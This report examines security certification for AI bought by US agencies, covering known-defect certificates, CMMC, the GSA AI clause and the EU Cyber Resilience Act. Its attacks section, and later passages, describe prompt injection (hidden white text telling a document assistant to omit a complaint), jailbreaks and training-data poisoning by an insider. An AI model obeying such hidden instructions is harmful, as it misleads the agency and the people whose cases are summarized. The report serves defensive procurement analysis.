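# Security certification requirements in government purchases of AI

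## How governments buy AI and what a security certificate says

Before a government buys technology, it can demand proof of security, usually in the form of a certification. This is a formal statement, by the supplier or an outside assessor, that a product or the company behind it meets a stated security requirement. US agencies have asked for such statements about software and contractors' computer networks for years, and they now ask for them about artificial intelligence. Federal contracts came to about $834 billion in fiscal 2025, according to McCarter's *Flag On The Field* (2026), a law firm's guide to selling AI to the government. Companies also often carry federal requirements over into their commercial business, as Schoemaker (2024) points out in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*. But these forms and standards developed around software whose defects people can list and repair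 one at a time, whereas a trained model can fail on more inputs than anyone can list.

For example, an agency making a small purchase wants a document assistant, a program that uses a large language model (a model trained on text to produce text) to read case files, summarize them and draft replies. The contracting officer, the official who can bind the government to a contract, asks the supplier to certify that the assistant is secure, and the supplier signs.

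That sentence could mean several different things. It could mean that no published flaw remains unrepaired in any of the product's software, or that the supplier runs its own offices and servers carefully and controls who can log in and what they can see. It could mean that someone attacked the assistant in a test and it mostly resisted. It could also be a promise that the supplier will tell the agency when something goes wrong. Any one of these can be true while the rest are false. For example, a company with faultless password rules can sell an assistant that obeys instructions somebody hid in a case file. The date matters too, since the supplier may replace the model a week after signing.

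### From solicitation to renewal

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, laid out the stages of an AI purchase in a memorandum titled *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The memorandum covers tools whose main purpose is AI, including the document assistant. It does not cover common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, and it does not apply to national security systems or the intelligence agencies.

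Before any supplier hears of the purchase, the agency convenes a team, which usually includes cybersecurity staff. It also lists the risks and makes a first judgment on whether the use is "high-impact", meaning that the system's output would be the main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, services or safety. An assistant that summarizes old correspondence probably isn't high-impact, but one whose drafts settle benefit claims could be. The agency then studies the market and, where practical, asks for demonstrations in conditions close to real use, including the features of its own network.

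The next step is the solicitation, the public document that invites offers. A security requirement has the most force at this stage, because a supplier that cannot meet it has no reason to bid. While comparing offers, agencies must test the proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable" and should consider building a test environment on government systems. OMB describes this testing as a way to learn a product's capabilities and limitations, so an agency that also wants someone to test the assistant by attacking it has to request that itself.

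Once the contract is awarded, the supplier's answers become contractual duties. Some security clauses long predate AI. McCarter puts the minimum for an AI supplier at 15 basic controls (individual safeguards, such as limiting who can open a file), rising to 110 where a defense contractor's system handles sensitive unclassified information. These rules are changing. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) directs its contracting officers to use a rewritten part of the federal purchasing rulebook on information and supply chain security instead of the codified text. According to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, other parts of the rewrite arrange the rules by stage: before solicitation, from solicitation to award, and after award.

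Other clauses are specific to AI. In October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies buy through, put a clause for language models into effect. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists document tools among the covered products if the language model is a material feature and government data passes through it. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from the standing regulations that becomes policy immediately. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that the clause stays in place until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The clause lets the government run automated assessments of the model and suspend its use at any time. Suppliers must generally keep government data on agreed premises or in cloud services authorized by the Federal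 Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

After signing a contract, the agency cannot use the assistant until an agency official grants an authorization to operate, a written decision that the system may run with whatever risk remains. If the system has a known weakness, the official can issue a risk acceptance at this point, which is a recorded decision to use the system despite that weakness.

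The 2025 memorandum applies to any option to extend a contract that an agency exercises from late September 2025 onward, even if the agency bought the assistant under older terms. Between purchase and renewal, OMB wants contracts to let the agency evaluate the system regularly, perhaps every quarter, on test data the supplier cannot see. It also encourages agencies to require suppliers to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or else return to the old one.

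### Who vouches for the supplier

In self-attestation, a supplier makes a statement about itself that no outside party checks. Until January 2026, agencies had to collect a self-attestation from software producers before using certain third-party software. Producers filled out a common form from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) ended the government-wide rule. Agencies may still use the form, but each agency head now decides what assurance to require.

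A third-party assessment is done by an accredited body independent of both supplier and buyer. A supplier or assessor reports whether a requirement has been met, whereas in government authorization an official decides whether the result is acceptable to the agency.

The government can also do the checking itself. Schoemaker describes a three-step scale at the Defense Department. A supplier's self-assessment earned low confidence, a department review of its security plans with an interview earned medium, and an on-site inspection earned high. The department built the scale after a 2019 audit of nine contractors found many controls missing, including some of the most basic. All nine had vouched for their own security. A later draft rule estimated that self-assessment would cost about $14,300 a year per company and outside assessment with certification $37,000.

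One kind of statement is often based on another. An official who authorizes the document assistant may rely on an assessor's findings, and the assessor may rely on documents the supplier wrote. Few companies that sell such an assistant trained its underlying model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a contractor under the GSA clause can show it vetted its subcontractors by using their own attestations or existing audit and FedRAMP documents, but it remains responsible for a model it does not control. The company that signs the agency's certificate may therefore know the model only from another company's documents.

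### What a false statement costs

A supplier's score for its own security can differ widely from an assessor's. LOGZONE, an Alabama company with Navy contracts for logistics and inventory services, had to score its own compliance with a federal standard of security controls on a scale from -203 to 110. It gave itself 110 in October 2021. Government assessors gave it -170 in February 2024, as Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) reports. Because the scores are more than two years apart, the second does not by itself prove that the first was false when LOGZONE filed it, but the government alleged that controls had been missing since May 2021. LOGZONE paid $507,144 in June 2026 to settle. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* states that the claims are allegations only, with no finding of liability.

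The case arose under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against cheating the government out of money. According to the U.S. Code's *False claims*, anyone who knowingly presents a false claim for payment, or knowingly makes a false statement material to one, owes three times the government's damages plus a civil penalty. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for whether a statement is true, and the government need not prove an intent to defraud. A statement is "material" if it has a natural tendency to influence payment. A supplier that reports its own violation within 30 days, before any case has begun, and then cooperates fully may owe double damages instead of triple.

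Private persons can also sue in the government's name, so a supplier's own engineers can bring a case based on what they know. Private persons filed a record 1,297 such suits in fiscal 2025, and total recoveries passed $6.8 billion, also a record, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Very little of that money came from computer security cases. JD Supra's *DOJ's 2025 FCA Statistics* attributes $5.7 billion to healthcare and counts nine cybersecurity settlements. These settlements can be small for a large firm. Honeywell Aerospace paid about $2 million in September 2026 over security terms in a defense contract, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement* (2026).

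The government could show much more easily that a certificate for the document assistant was false if the certificate named specific controls. An inspector can count the controls if the supplier certifies that it has put 110 named ones in place. If the supplier instead certifies that the assistant "is secure", a court would first have to settle what the parties meant.

### How an ordinary flaw gets a number and a patch

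The most definite security claim a supplier can make about ordinary software is that it contains no known, unrepaired vulnerabilities. That claim makes sense only because a public system tracks known vulnerabilities.

Suppose the assistant opens PDF files with free software that thousands of other products also use. A researcher discovers that a malformed file can make this software run an attacker's code, and she tells its developers privately. An organization authorized to issue CVE identifiers, often the software's own maker, assigns one to the flaw. The identifier is a unique number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, which the nonprofit MITRE runs. The developers fix the code and release a new version, called the patch. The flaw becomes public, ideally once the patch is ready, and users remove it from their copies by installing the patch.

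The flaw also enters the National Vulnerability Database, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. The database adds information that security teams need to act, which eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) says includes severity scores, the products affected, and links to advisories and patches. The scores follow a common scale from 0 to 10. A buyer with a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, can look up each component and see which flaws are still open. OMB lets agencies include a right to that list in their contracts.

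Even for ordinary software, NIST has fallen behind in maintaining this register. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, as NIST (2026) reported in April. Its staff added details to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not keep up. NIST now adds details only for flaws that meet its priority criteria and lists the others as "lowest priority". It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organization that submitted the flaw has supplied one. A certificate of "no known severe vulnerabilities" may thus rely on a score from the maker of the flawed product, or be issued despite a flaw that nobody has scored yet.

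### Models, systems and the attacks on them

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the AI model from the AI system, two things that buyers easily confuse. The model is the set of parameters that training produces, a very long list of numbers. The system is the model together with the software, data and tools around it. The PDF component in the document assistant is part of the system, and the CVE process handles flaws in it well. A model vulnerability arises from training, without any coding error, and lets someone make the model break its security policy. The CVE process registers separate flaws in named products, so it handles such vulnerabilities poorly.

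An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. Musser and colleagues cite image and voice recognition systems that researchers fooled with changes no person would notice.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material a model reads so that the model follows them against its user's wishes. The document assistant is exposed to this risk whenever it opens a file from outside the agency.

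A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but more often the victim in a prompt injection.

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from so that the model later behaves badly or unreliably. The tampering happens before the agency sees the product, and even the supplier may not know about it.

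Attackers can steal a model's weights, also called its parameters, or its data. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the supplier's safeguards, and researchers have reconstructed private training data from finished models.

A supplier's ordinary security controls protect well against a thief who breaks into a server, but much less well against a hidden instruction, which reaches the model through the same channel as the agency's legitimate documents.

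### Where opinion divides

People who accept all of this still disagree about what the agency should have asked for. Some would have the supplier certify that its product is free of known defects, as with other software. Others would certify the supplier's security controls and worry less about the individual product. A third group thinks the agency learns little until someone tests the model itself. There is also a case for relying mainly on requirements that the supplier report incidents and changes throughout the contract. Some critics hold that certification does more harm than good because it produces paperwork and keeps capable suppliers away.

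Much of the disagreement is about three questions of fact. Can a model's weaknesses be captured in a finite list? Can developers fix the weaknesses they find, and if not, what does passing a test show? And do waivers, the written permissions to buy or use a product that falls short of a requirement, remain exceptions once most products on the market need one?

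## The view that suppliers should certify freedom from known defects

The simplest promise an agency can ask of a supplier is that its product has no publicly known flaws. Members of Congress have twice tried to require this promise by law in government purchasing, for internet-connected devices in 2017 and for the Department of Homeland Security's technology contracts in 2021 and 2022, but both attempts failed. The European Union has enacted a narrower version, which manufacturers must follow from December 2027.

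### Why supporters like the list

Supporters of the 2017 bill argued that sellers had little incentive to make devices secure. The maker of a cheap camera loses very little if its security is bad, because most buyers can't tell it from a good one and criminals who take it over often use it to attack someone else. In October 2016 attackers used Mirai, malicious software that hijacked huge numbers of devices, to cause internet outages around the world. Senator Mark Warner, the bill's main sponsor, spoke of an "obvious market failure" in his office's announcement, *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve Cybersecurity of "Internet-of-Things" (IoT) Devices* (2017). In the same announcement Bruce Schneier, a security specialist at Harvard, argued that the market would not fix this because neither buyers nor sellers have a reason to look beyond their own interests. Jonathan Zittrain,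 also of Harvard, liked the idea of using federal purchasing instead of direct regulation and expected other customers to benefit too.

A known-defect list suits this purpose because it leaves little room for dispute. Suppose the supplier of the document assistant certifies that no component had an unrepaired flaw listed in the National Vulnerability Database on March 1. Anyone with the list of components can check that claim with ordinary scanning software, which compares the list with the database automatically, so the agency needs no attack team or accredited assessor. If the government later sues over a false certificate, a supplier that never consulted this free public database will find it hard to deny that it was reckless.

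The rule also determines who pays to deal with old flaws. Supporters would rather have the seller include that cost in its price, because a manufacturer can repair a flaw once for all its customers before it sells the product. After the sale, each agency has to find the flaw itself and then either install a patch or isolate the product from the rest of its network. A seller that can't repair a flaw has to disclose it, so the buyer at least knows about it before signing. In ITPro's *US government set to outlaw leaky software in the military*, Paul Baird of Qualys, a company that sells vulnerability scanning, called the combination of selling products without known flaws and notifying buyers of later ones "an obvious best practice".

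Chris Gould of the security firm Reliance acsn cautioned in the same article that the attackers who most threaten national defense are likely to be foreign states, which tend to use unpublished flaws. ITPro answered with the case of APT41, a hacking group linked to China, which broke into at least six US government networks partly through Log4Shell, a public flaw in a widely used logging component. So known flaws matter even against capable attackers. But the case is weaker evidence for requiring a certificate at the time of sale, because Log4Shell became public in December 2021, when the component was already running in products that agencies had bought years before. A certificate issued in 2020 would have been true even though the product contained the flaw. Mirai is also an imperfect example, because it spread mainly by trying factory-set passwords, which a ban on fixed passwords addresses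 more directly than a list of flaws does.

### The 2017 bill, step by step

Warner and three other senators, two of them Republicans, introduced the *Internet of Things (IoT) Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2017* (S. 1691) in the U.S. Congress. It covered any physical object that regularly connects to the internet and can process data. That would have included a camera that reads license plates at an agency's gate, along with the model inside it, but not the document assistant, which is pure software. The bill would have given OMB 180 days to issue guidelines requiring a set of clauses in contracts for such devices.

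The first clause required the contractor to certify in writing that, "at the time of submitting the proposal", the camera had no hardware, software or firmware component with a known security vulnerability or defect on the relevant lists. (Firmware is the program stored in a device's own hardware.) This was a self-attestation, and a flaw that became public a week after the bid would not have made it false. The contractor also had to certify that the camera could accept authenticated updates, used current industry-standard protocols, and had no fixed passwords for remote administration, updates or communication.

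The bill counted defects listed in the National Vulnerability Database or in any other credible, similar database that OMB's director selected. It set no threshold of severity, so even a trivial listed flaw would have blocked the certificate.

A contractor whose camera had a listed flaw could apply for a waiver when submitting its proposal. The application had to identify the flaw, include any mitigation (steps that would limit or remove an attacker's ability to use the flaw), and justify why the agency could use the camera securely despite the flaw. For the license-plate camera, the contractor might name a flaw in the web page for administrators, propose that the agency block access to that page from outside the building, and explain why an attacker could not then get in.

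An agency head who approved had to give the contractor a written statement that the agency accepted the risks of using the device with the known vulnerability "as represented by the contractor". This is the kind of risk acceptance described in the first section, except that it comes before the purchase and from the top of the agency. The sponsors' fact sheet, by Warner, Gardner and colleagues, gave the decision to the agency's chief information officer, but the bill named the agency head. Because of the statement's closing words, a contractor that had described a serious flaw as minor might have found in a dispute that the agency had accepted only the minor risk.

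After the award, the contractor had to notify the agency of any vulnerability or defect it learned of during the contract, whether from a researcher or in some other way. It had to keep the software updatable, and to repair or replace the device in a timely manner if an update could not fix a newly discovered flaw. It also had to tell the agency how the device received updates and when security support would end.

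The bill would have allowed other exceptions besides the waiver for a listed flaw. An agency could petition OMB for permission to buy a very simple device if a compliant one was unfeasible or uneconomic. OMB would then set substitute protections, such as isolating the device on a separate part of the network. Agencies could also accept an outside standard or their own evaluation process if it was at least as strict. After five years, OMB could waive the guidelines in whole or in part.

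The bill left a gap between the certificate and the duty to notify. The certificate covered only flaws on a list, while the duty to notify covered flaws that the contractor learned of during the contract. Read literally, neither covered a flaw that the contractor had discovered before bidding and told nobody about. Warner and colleagues' fact sheet described a broader duty for vendors to disclose vulnerabilities they identified, but the bill's text didn't clearly create one.

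### The Chamber of Commerce's objections and the 2018 draft

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members would have had to sign these certificates, reviewed the bill line by line in *Preliminary Feedback on S. 1691* (2017). It opposed much of the bill but shared the aim of helping agencies buy secure devices.

Some objections were about the list. The Chamber argued that nobody could tell exactly what "known" meant as long as OMB could add a database of its choosing. It also wanted a severity threshold, because certifying against every minor entry would overwhelm contractors and agencies with data of little use. This complaint is fair, and a small amendment could have addressed it. But a threshold also has a weakness, because the severity score may now come from the maker of the flawed component.

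The objection about disclosure is harder to answer. Publishing a flaw puts it on the list, and under the bill a listed flaw could stop the company from bidding until an agency granted a waiver. The Chamber warned that this would discourage firms from looking for flaws and disclosing them early. A competitor that never looked would have no listed flaws to declare and could sign the certification. The duty to notify after the award would have reduced this problem but not removed it, because firms would still have gained by staying silent during the bidding.

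The Chamber also disputed that the seller should pay for repairs. It described updates as a commercial offering, often part of a service contract, and proposed requiring repairs "at negotiated cost". Supporters could accept much of this. If suppliers raise their bids to cover repairs, agencies comparing offers can see the cost of security, which the price of a cheap, insecure product does not show. But that only helps if agencies are willing to choose the more expensive offer, and the Chamber complained that they were biased toward the lowest acceptable price.

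The Chamber also objected that the bill's definition of a device covered both military equipment and connected dishwashers. The bill never defined "contractor", so it was unclear whether the company that made a component or the one that assembled and sold the system had to fix a flaw. The Chamber's complaint that devices got "one-size-fits-all" treatment was somewhat overstated, since the bill made exceptions for simple devices and for equivalent standards.

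By June 2018 the bill had changed a great deal. The new version circulated as a redline showing edits made in May by BSA, a trade association of software companies, and others made by the bill's writers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce added only a few suggestions, such as keeping databases of government devices out of public view. Its *State of Negotiations Regarding S. 1691* (2018) records that the Chamber then moved to a neutral position.

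The redlined bill dropped the supplier's promise that a device had no known defects. Instead, OMB would set baseline requirements on matters such as updates, passwords and the handling of known vulnerabilities, in line with existing voluntary standards where practicable. The supplier would attest in writing that its device met these requirements. According to the Chamber's summary, devices could now contain known vulnerabilities when agencies bought them, as long as the contractor ran a program for receiving and resolving reports of flaws. The drafters also deleted the supplier's duties to notify the agency of flaws discovered later and to repair or replace devices. They removed personal computers, smartphones and mainframes from the definition of covered devices. Agencies could still grant waivers in limited circumstances, and the agency head still had to accept the risk in writing.

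ProPublica's *Internet of Things (IoT) Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2017* (2017) lists no major action on the revised bill after August 1, 2017, when the Senate referred it to committee.

### From a list of defects to NIST standards

The sponsors tried again in 2019 with a bill that used a different mechanism. According to the security company Rapid7 (2019), NIST would recommend how makers of connected devices should handle secure development, identity management, patching and configuration. OMB would issue guidelines consistent with those recommendations and review them at least every five years, and the devices agencies bought would have to comply. NIST would also work with researchers and industry on guidance for disclosing vulnerabilities.

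A similar House bill, introduced by Representative Robin Kelly, passed the Senate and became law in December 2020. ITPro's *Senate passes minimum security standards for federal IoT devices* explains that connected devices bought by the government must meet NIST's minimum recommendations. According to the article, sellers must also notify agencies of vulnerabilities that could expose the government to attack, which restores something like the 2017 notification clause. The Act also allows waivers, but they now cover departures from the standards instead of a specific catalogued flaw.

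The two approaches can give opposite answers about the same camera. A camera with one minor listed flaw would have failed the 2017 certificate, but it might well meet the standards if its maker patches promptly and handles researchers' reports well. Another camera might have no listed flaws, perhaps because nobody has ever examined it, and no means of receiving updates. It could meet the certificate's requirement on known defects but would probably fail the standards. (S. 1691 would have caught this second camera too, through its separate update requirement.) The standards approach seems the better guide to how a device will fare over five years of use, but the buyer has to judge the quality of a process and can no longer test a supplier's claim by looking up a number.

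### Section 6722 and the Department of Homeland Security

A 2021 bill revived the known-defect certificate and extended it from devices to software and services, so it would have covered a product like the document assistant. The *DHS Software Supply Chain Risk Management Act of 2021* (H.R. 4611) directed the Department of Homeland Security to require a bill of materials from everyone who bid on a covered technology contract. Under the bill, bidders had to certify that no listed component had a published flaw that could weaken the security of the finished product or service. Published flaws included those in the National Vulnerability Database, as before, and those in any database tracking flaws in open-source or third-party software that the department designated together with the government's cybersecurity agency. Companies with existing contracts also had to provide the certification.

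Under H.R. 4611, the bidder had to notify the department of each vulnerability it identified and describe its plan to mitigate, repair or resolve it. The bill had no waiver and did not require any official to accept the remaining risk in writing, whereas S. 1691 would have required the agency head to do so.

The House passed H.R. 4611 by 412 votes to 2 in October 2021, but the bill died in a Senate committee, according to LegiScan's *DHS Software Supply Chain Risk Management Act of 2021* (2021). The proposal returned the next year as section 6722 of H.R. 7900, the House's defense authorization bill for fiscal 2023, and the passages ITPro quoted from that section match H.R. 4611. The House passed H.R. 7900 on July 14, 2022, according to Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022). Some readers, including ITPro, took the section for a ban on any software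 with a single flaw. ITPro named the Defense Department as the buyer, then noted that a supplier could still sell its software if it listed the vulnerabilities and gave plans for dealing with them.

Trade groups for the technology industry wrote to the leaders of four congressional committees that September and called the section "vague" and "internally inconsistent". The charge of inconsistency has some force, because one paragraph required the supplier to certify that there were no known flaws and the next required a plan for the known flaws. A sensible official would have read the two together, as a certificate with exceptions, but a supplier facing triple damages for a false statement might not want to rely on that reading. The groups also warned that the department could end up unable to buy almost any of the newest and most secure technology. They argued that some flaws pose so little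 risk that suppliers are right never to fix them.

Kurt Seifried of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, was more sympathetic. In *Writing Good Legislation is Hard* (2022), he thought that a company with a mature security program probably complied already or could do so without much extra work, since it would already list its components and track vulnerabilities and would only need to share the results. His main criticism was that public vulnerability lists covered too little. The CVE program, which feeds the National Vulnerability Database, was then handling fewer than 20,000 vulnerabilities a year, while one popular collection of Python software alone held 350,000 packages. The program had only limited coverage of cloud services and did not cover deliberate backdoors. He also found it unclear how far a supplier's duty went when its service ran on top of another company's. NIST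 has processed far more entries since, but that doesn't fill the gaps he described, which are in what people report.

The House and Senate armed services committees left section 6722 out of the final defense act in December 2022, as FedScoop's *Software supply chain amendment omitted from NDAA text* reported. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, welcomed the decision, saying it would help existing work on a common approach to component lists. The White House had already chosen a different approach in a September 2022 memo, which directed agencies to collect self-attestations from suppliers about how they develop their software. OMB ended that government-wide rule in January 2026.

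### The European Union and the word "exploitable"

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) goes further than any of the US bills in one respect, because it applies to products sold to anyone. A manufacturer must declare that its product meets the Act's requirements before selling it in the EU. An annex to the Act requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", where applicable and on the basis of the manufacturer's own assessment of cybersecurity risk.

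The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions. Suppose the flaw in the document assistant's PDF component lies in the code for playing video inside a PDF, and the supplier has removed that feature. The component still has an entry in the database, so a strict certificate like the one in S. 1691 would be false without a waiver. Under the European rule, the supplier could argue that nobody can reach the flaw in this product, so there is nothing to fix. If the assistant does play the video, the supplier has to repair the flaw before selling the product.

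This addresses much of the American industry's complaint about harmless entries, but it also makes the rule harder to check. A buyer can look up whether a component has a listed flaw, but judging whether an attacker could use that flaw requires understanding how the supplier built the product. In practice, the buyer will often rely on the supplier's word. The European rule is not limited to any particular database, however, so a flaw that the manufacturer found and did not disclose would seem to count as known. That would close the gap in the 2017 bill.

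Manufacturers have a separate duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are using. Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that a vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A demonstration by a well-meaning researcher does not alone meet that test. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares this category with the "known exploited vulnerabilities" that the US government tracks. Both categories are much smaller than the set of exploitable flaws, which is smaller than the full list of known flaws.

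The reporting duty took effect on September 11, 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of active exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available. Most other duties, including the bar on known exploitable vulnerabilities, apply from December 11, 2027. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives these deadlines and a maximum fine of €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No authority has yet had to decide what counts as known and exploitable. The Commission sees the Act as more urgent because of recent AI models with cybersecurity skills, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for businesses to tackle sweeping new cybersecurity demands*.

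Article 5 of the Act, *Procurement or use of products with digital elements*, lets member states add security requirements when they buy products for specific purposes, including defense and national security. These requirements must be consistent with EU law, necessary and proportionate. Member states must also ensure that public buyers take the Act's essential requirements into account when buying covered products, including the manufacturer's ability to handle vulnerabilities. A ministry can therefore ask for more than the Act requires, such as a test of the model.

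Many AI products may fall outside the Act because their users never install anything. The Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 advises that remotely run software is not a covered product merely because users access it. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* (2026) adds that remote processing can come within scope when it supports the functions of a covered product. A document assistant that staff open in a web browser would probably fall outside the Act. If they installed it on their computers, it would count as a product, and the supplier's remote servers could be covered too.

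### What the certificate covers in a product with a model

Most of the document assistant is ordinary software, including the PDF component, a login page, a database for case files, a web server, and an interface through which the other parts send text to the model and get text back. The model runs on special server software that loads its parameters into memory and handles many requests at once. People find coding errors in all of these, the errors receive CVE identifiers, and developers patch them. An attacker who exploits one might read every case file in the system without involving the model. This alone makes a known-defect certificate worth having, provided it covers the servers where the model runs. Those servers often belong to another company, so Seifried's question about where a supplier's duty ends matters in practice.

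Suppose the supplier has patched every known defect and the certificate is true. Someone then submits a case file with a line of white text on a white page, telling the assistant to leave a certain complaint out of its summary, and the model obeys. No component has malfunctioned. The weakness lies in what the model learned, so no one can number and patch it as a separate error.

S. 1691 defined a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software or procedure that could help someone compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. This was broad enough to include weaknesses in an AI model, because the bill counted a program's associated data as software, and a model's parameters fit that description fairly well. But the certificate covered only vulnerabilities on a list, so the broad definition would have mattered only after the award, when the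 duty to notify had no such limit. A contractor would arguably have had to report every new way it learned of to fool its license-plate camera. People find new attacks on language models constantly, so for those the Chamber's prediction that notices would become unwieldy might have come true quickly.

The European wording raises the opposite difficulty. If a manufacturer knows that hidden instructions sometimes work on its assistant, and attackers could use them in practice, the product arguably has a known exploitable vulnerability when it goes on sale. Read that strictly, the rule could keep most language-model products within the Act's scope off the market. Regulators will more likely rely on the manufacturer's risk assessment and ask whether it has limited the damage such an attack can do. The rule would then work more like a duty to manage risk than a certificate of no defects.

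A component list could even make a model look safer than it is. Under a rule like section 6722, the supplier might list the model by name and version number as one of several hundred items. The agency's scanner would look up each item, probably find no entries for the model, and mark it as clean. A component that researchers have examined for years, and whose developers have repaired every known flaw, would get the same mark.

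## The view that buyers should certify the supplier's security controls

Some people argue that if nobody can list a model's defects, the buyer should first check how the supplier builds, stores and guards it. Even when a scanner finds no database entries for a model, the agency doesn't know who could change the training data or how many copies of the weights exist.

### Why check the company

The best argument for this view is that buyers can't detect some attacks by examining the product. Suppose a bribed employee adds a few hundred documents to the document assistant's training data so that it writes favorably about any file that mentions a certain company. The agency could test the assistant for months without entering that company's name. Rules on who may change the training data, with a log of every change, might stop the employee or at least expose him later. Testing also wouldn't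 reveal that someone had copied the model's weights from the supplier's servers, because the agency's assistant would work exactly as it did before.

An assessment of the supplier's controls also stays useful for longer than a test of its model. A supplier may replace its model several times a year. A test of the old model is weak evidence about the new one, but the rules for who can log in to the training servers probably stay the same. And several agencies can rely on one assessment, which helps an agency that is making a small purchase and has no security specialists.

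Controls are also definite enough to certify, because an assessor can check whether a login page requires a second proof of identity. The 2019 audit of nine defense contractors showed that buyers can't assume suppliers have basic controls in place, which is a good reason to send an outside assessor. The audit isn't evidence that companies with better controls sell models that are harder to fool.

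### How CMMC works

The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the most developed American scheme of this kind. It began with a provision in the defense policy law for fiscal 2020, and the department finalized it only in the autumn of 2025, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. In between, the department suspended a five-level first version and designed a simpler one with three levels.

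A contractor's level depends mainly on what government information it holds. Level 1 is for contractors with routine contract information that isn't meant for the public, such as a delivery schedule. They must meet 15 basic requirements and assess themselves every year. Level 2 is for contractors with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, such as technical drawings. They must meet the 110 requirements of NIST's Special Publication 800-171. Some contracts at this level accept a self-assessment, while others require an assessment by an accredited private firm. Both kinds last three years. Level 3 is for the most sensitive work. It adds 24 requirements aimed at well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services, and government assessors check compliance.

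At every level, a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still complies. Such an affirmation can lead to a False Claims Act case.

The 110 requirements cover both technology and office routine. Contractors must encrypt sensitive files, log who did what, escort visitors, and wipe disks before discarding them. They must also scan their own systems for vulnerabilities and repair what they find, so this approach also uses the known-defect list, which the supplier consults regularly.

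Assessors read documents, interview staff and test the controls. They use the same scoring scale as in the LOGZONE case. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails, depending on its importance. A contractor that met none would score -203. With 88 points, a contractor can get a conditional status and win the contract. It then has 180 days to meet the remaining requirements, but it can't postpone the most important ones.

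CMMC applies to the contractor's network, not to the product it sells. Suppose an Army office buys the document assistant and sends the supplier sensitive case files so its engineers can set up the product. CMMC covers the computers where the engineers keep those files. It does not specifically require the supplier to protect the model's weights, because the supplier trained the model on other data and the weights are not government information. A company could therefore pass at Level 2 while keeping its weights on a poorly guarded server elsewhere.

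Civilian agencies may soon ask for much the same controls. A rule proposed in June 2026 would apply to all contracts that involve controlled unclassified information, including commercial ones, except those for off-the-shelf products. National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026) notes that contractors would have to follow Revision 3 of the NIST standard, which is newer than the version behind CMMC's 110 requirements.

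### Sections 1512 and 1513 of the defense act

In December 2025, the U.S. Congress used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law, to direct the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI that the department acquires (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework fills the gap in coverage of weights, because it applies to the AI system and everything that goes into developing and running it, including source code, weights, training data, methods, and the software used to evaluate its trustworthiness.

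Congress listed what the framework has to deal with:

- insider threats and other risks from the department's own workforce
- training, including how to build up a body of AI security experts
- supply chains, with counterfeit parts and data poisoning as examples
- tampering by adversaries
- theft or accidental exposure of systems and data
- governance, continuous monitoring and incident reporting
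- commercial products for monitoring AI systems, which the department must evaluate

The framework must draw on NIST's existing publications as far as feasible, and the department must build it as "an extension or augmentation" of frameworks it already has, including CMMC. The law contains no explanation for this requirement, but a clear advantage is that CMMC already has assessors, a scoring method and contract clauses, and thousands of contractors have at least started preparing for it. A separate scheme for AI would need all of that again. The drawback is that an extension tends to keep the focus of the original, and CMMC focuses on keeping information secret.

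The strictest requirements are for the most capable AI systems, which hackers would most want to steal. Contractors that handle these must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which the government uses for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons. This is a lot to ask of a commercial developer, which may keep copies of a model's weights in many data centers. A thief needs only the worst-guarded copy, so giving the Pentagon its own closely guarded copy would protect its data but wouldn't prevent the theft. To meet the aim in full, the company would also have to change how it runs its commercial business. Crowell & Moring expect the Pentagon's buying power to influence security standards well beyond defense, and the effect would probably be largest in this tier.

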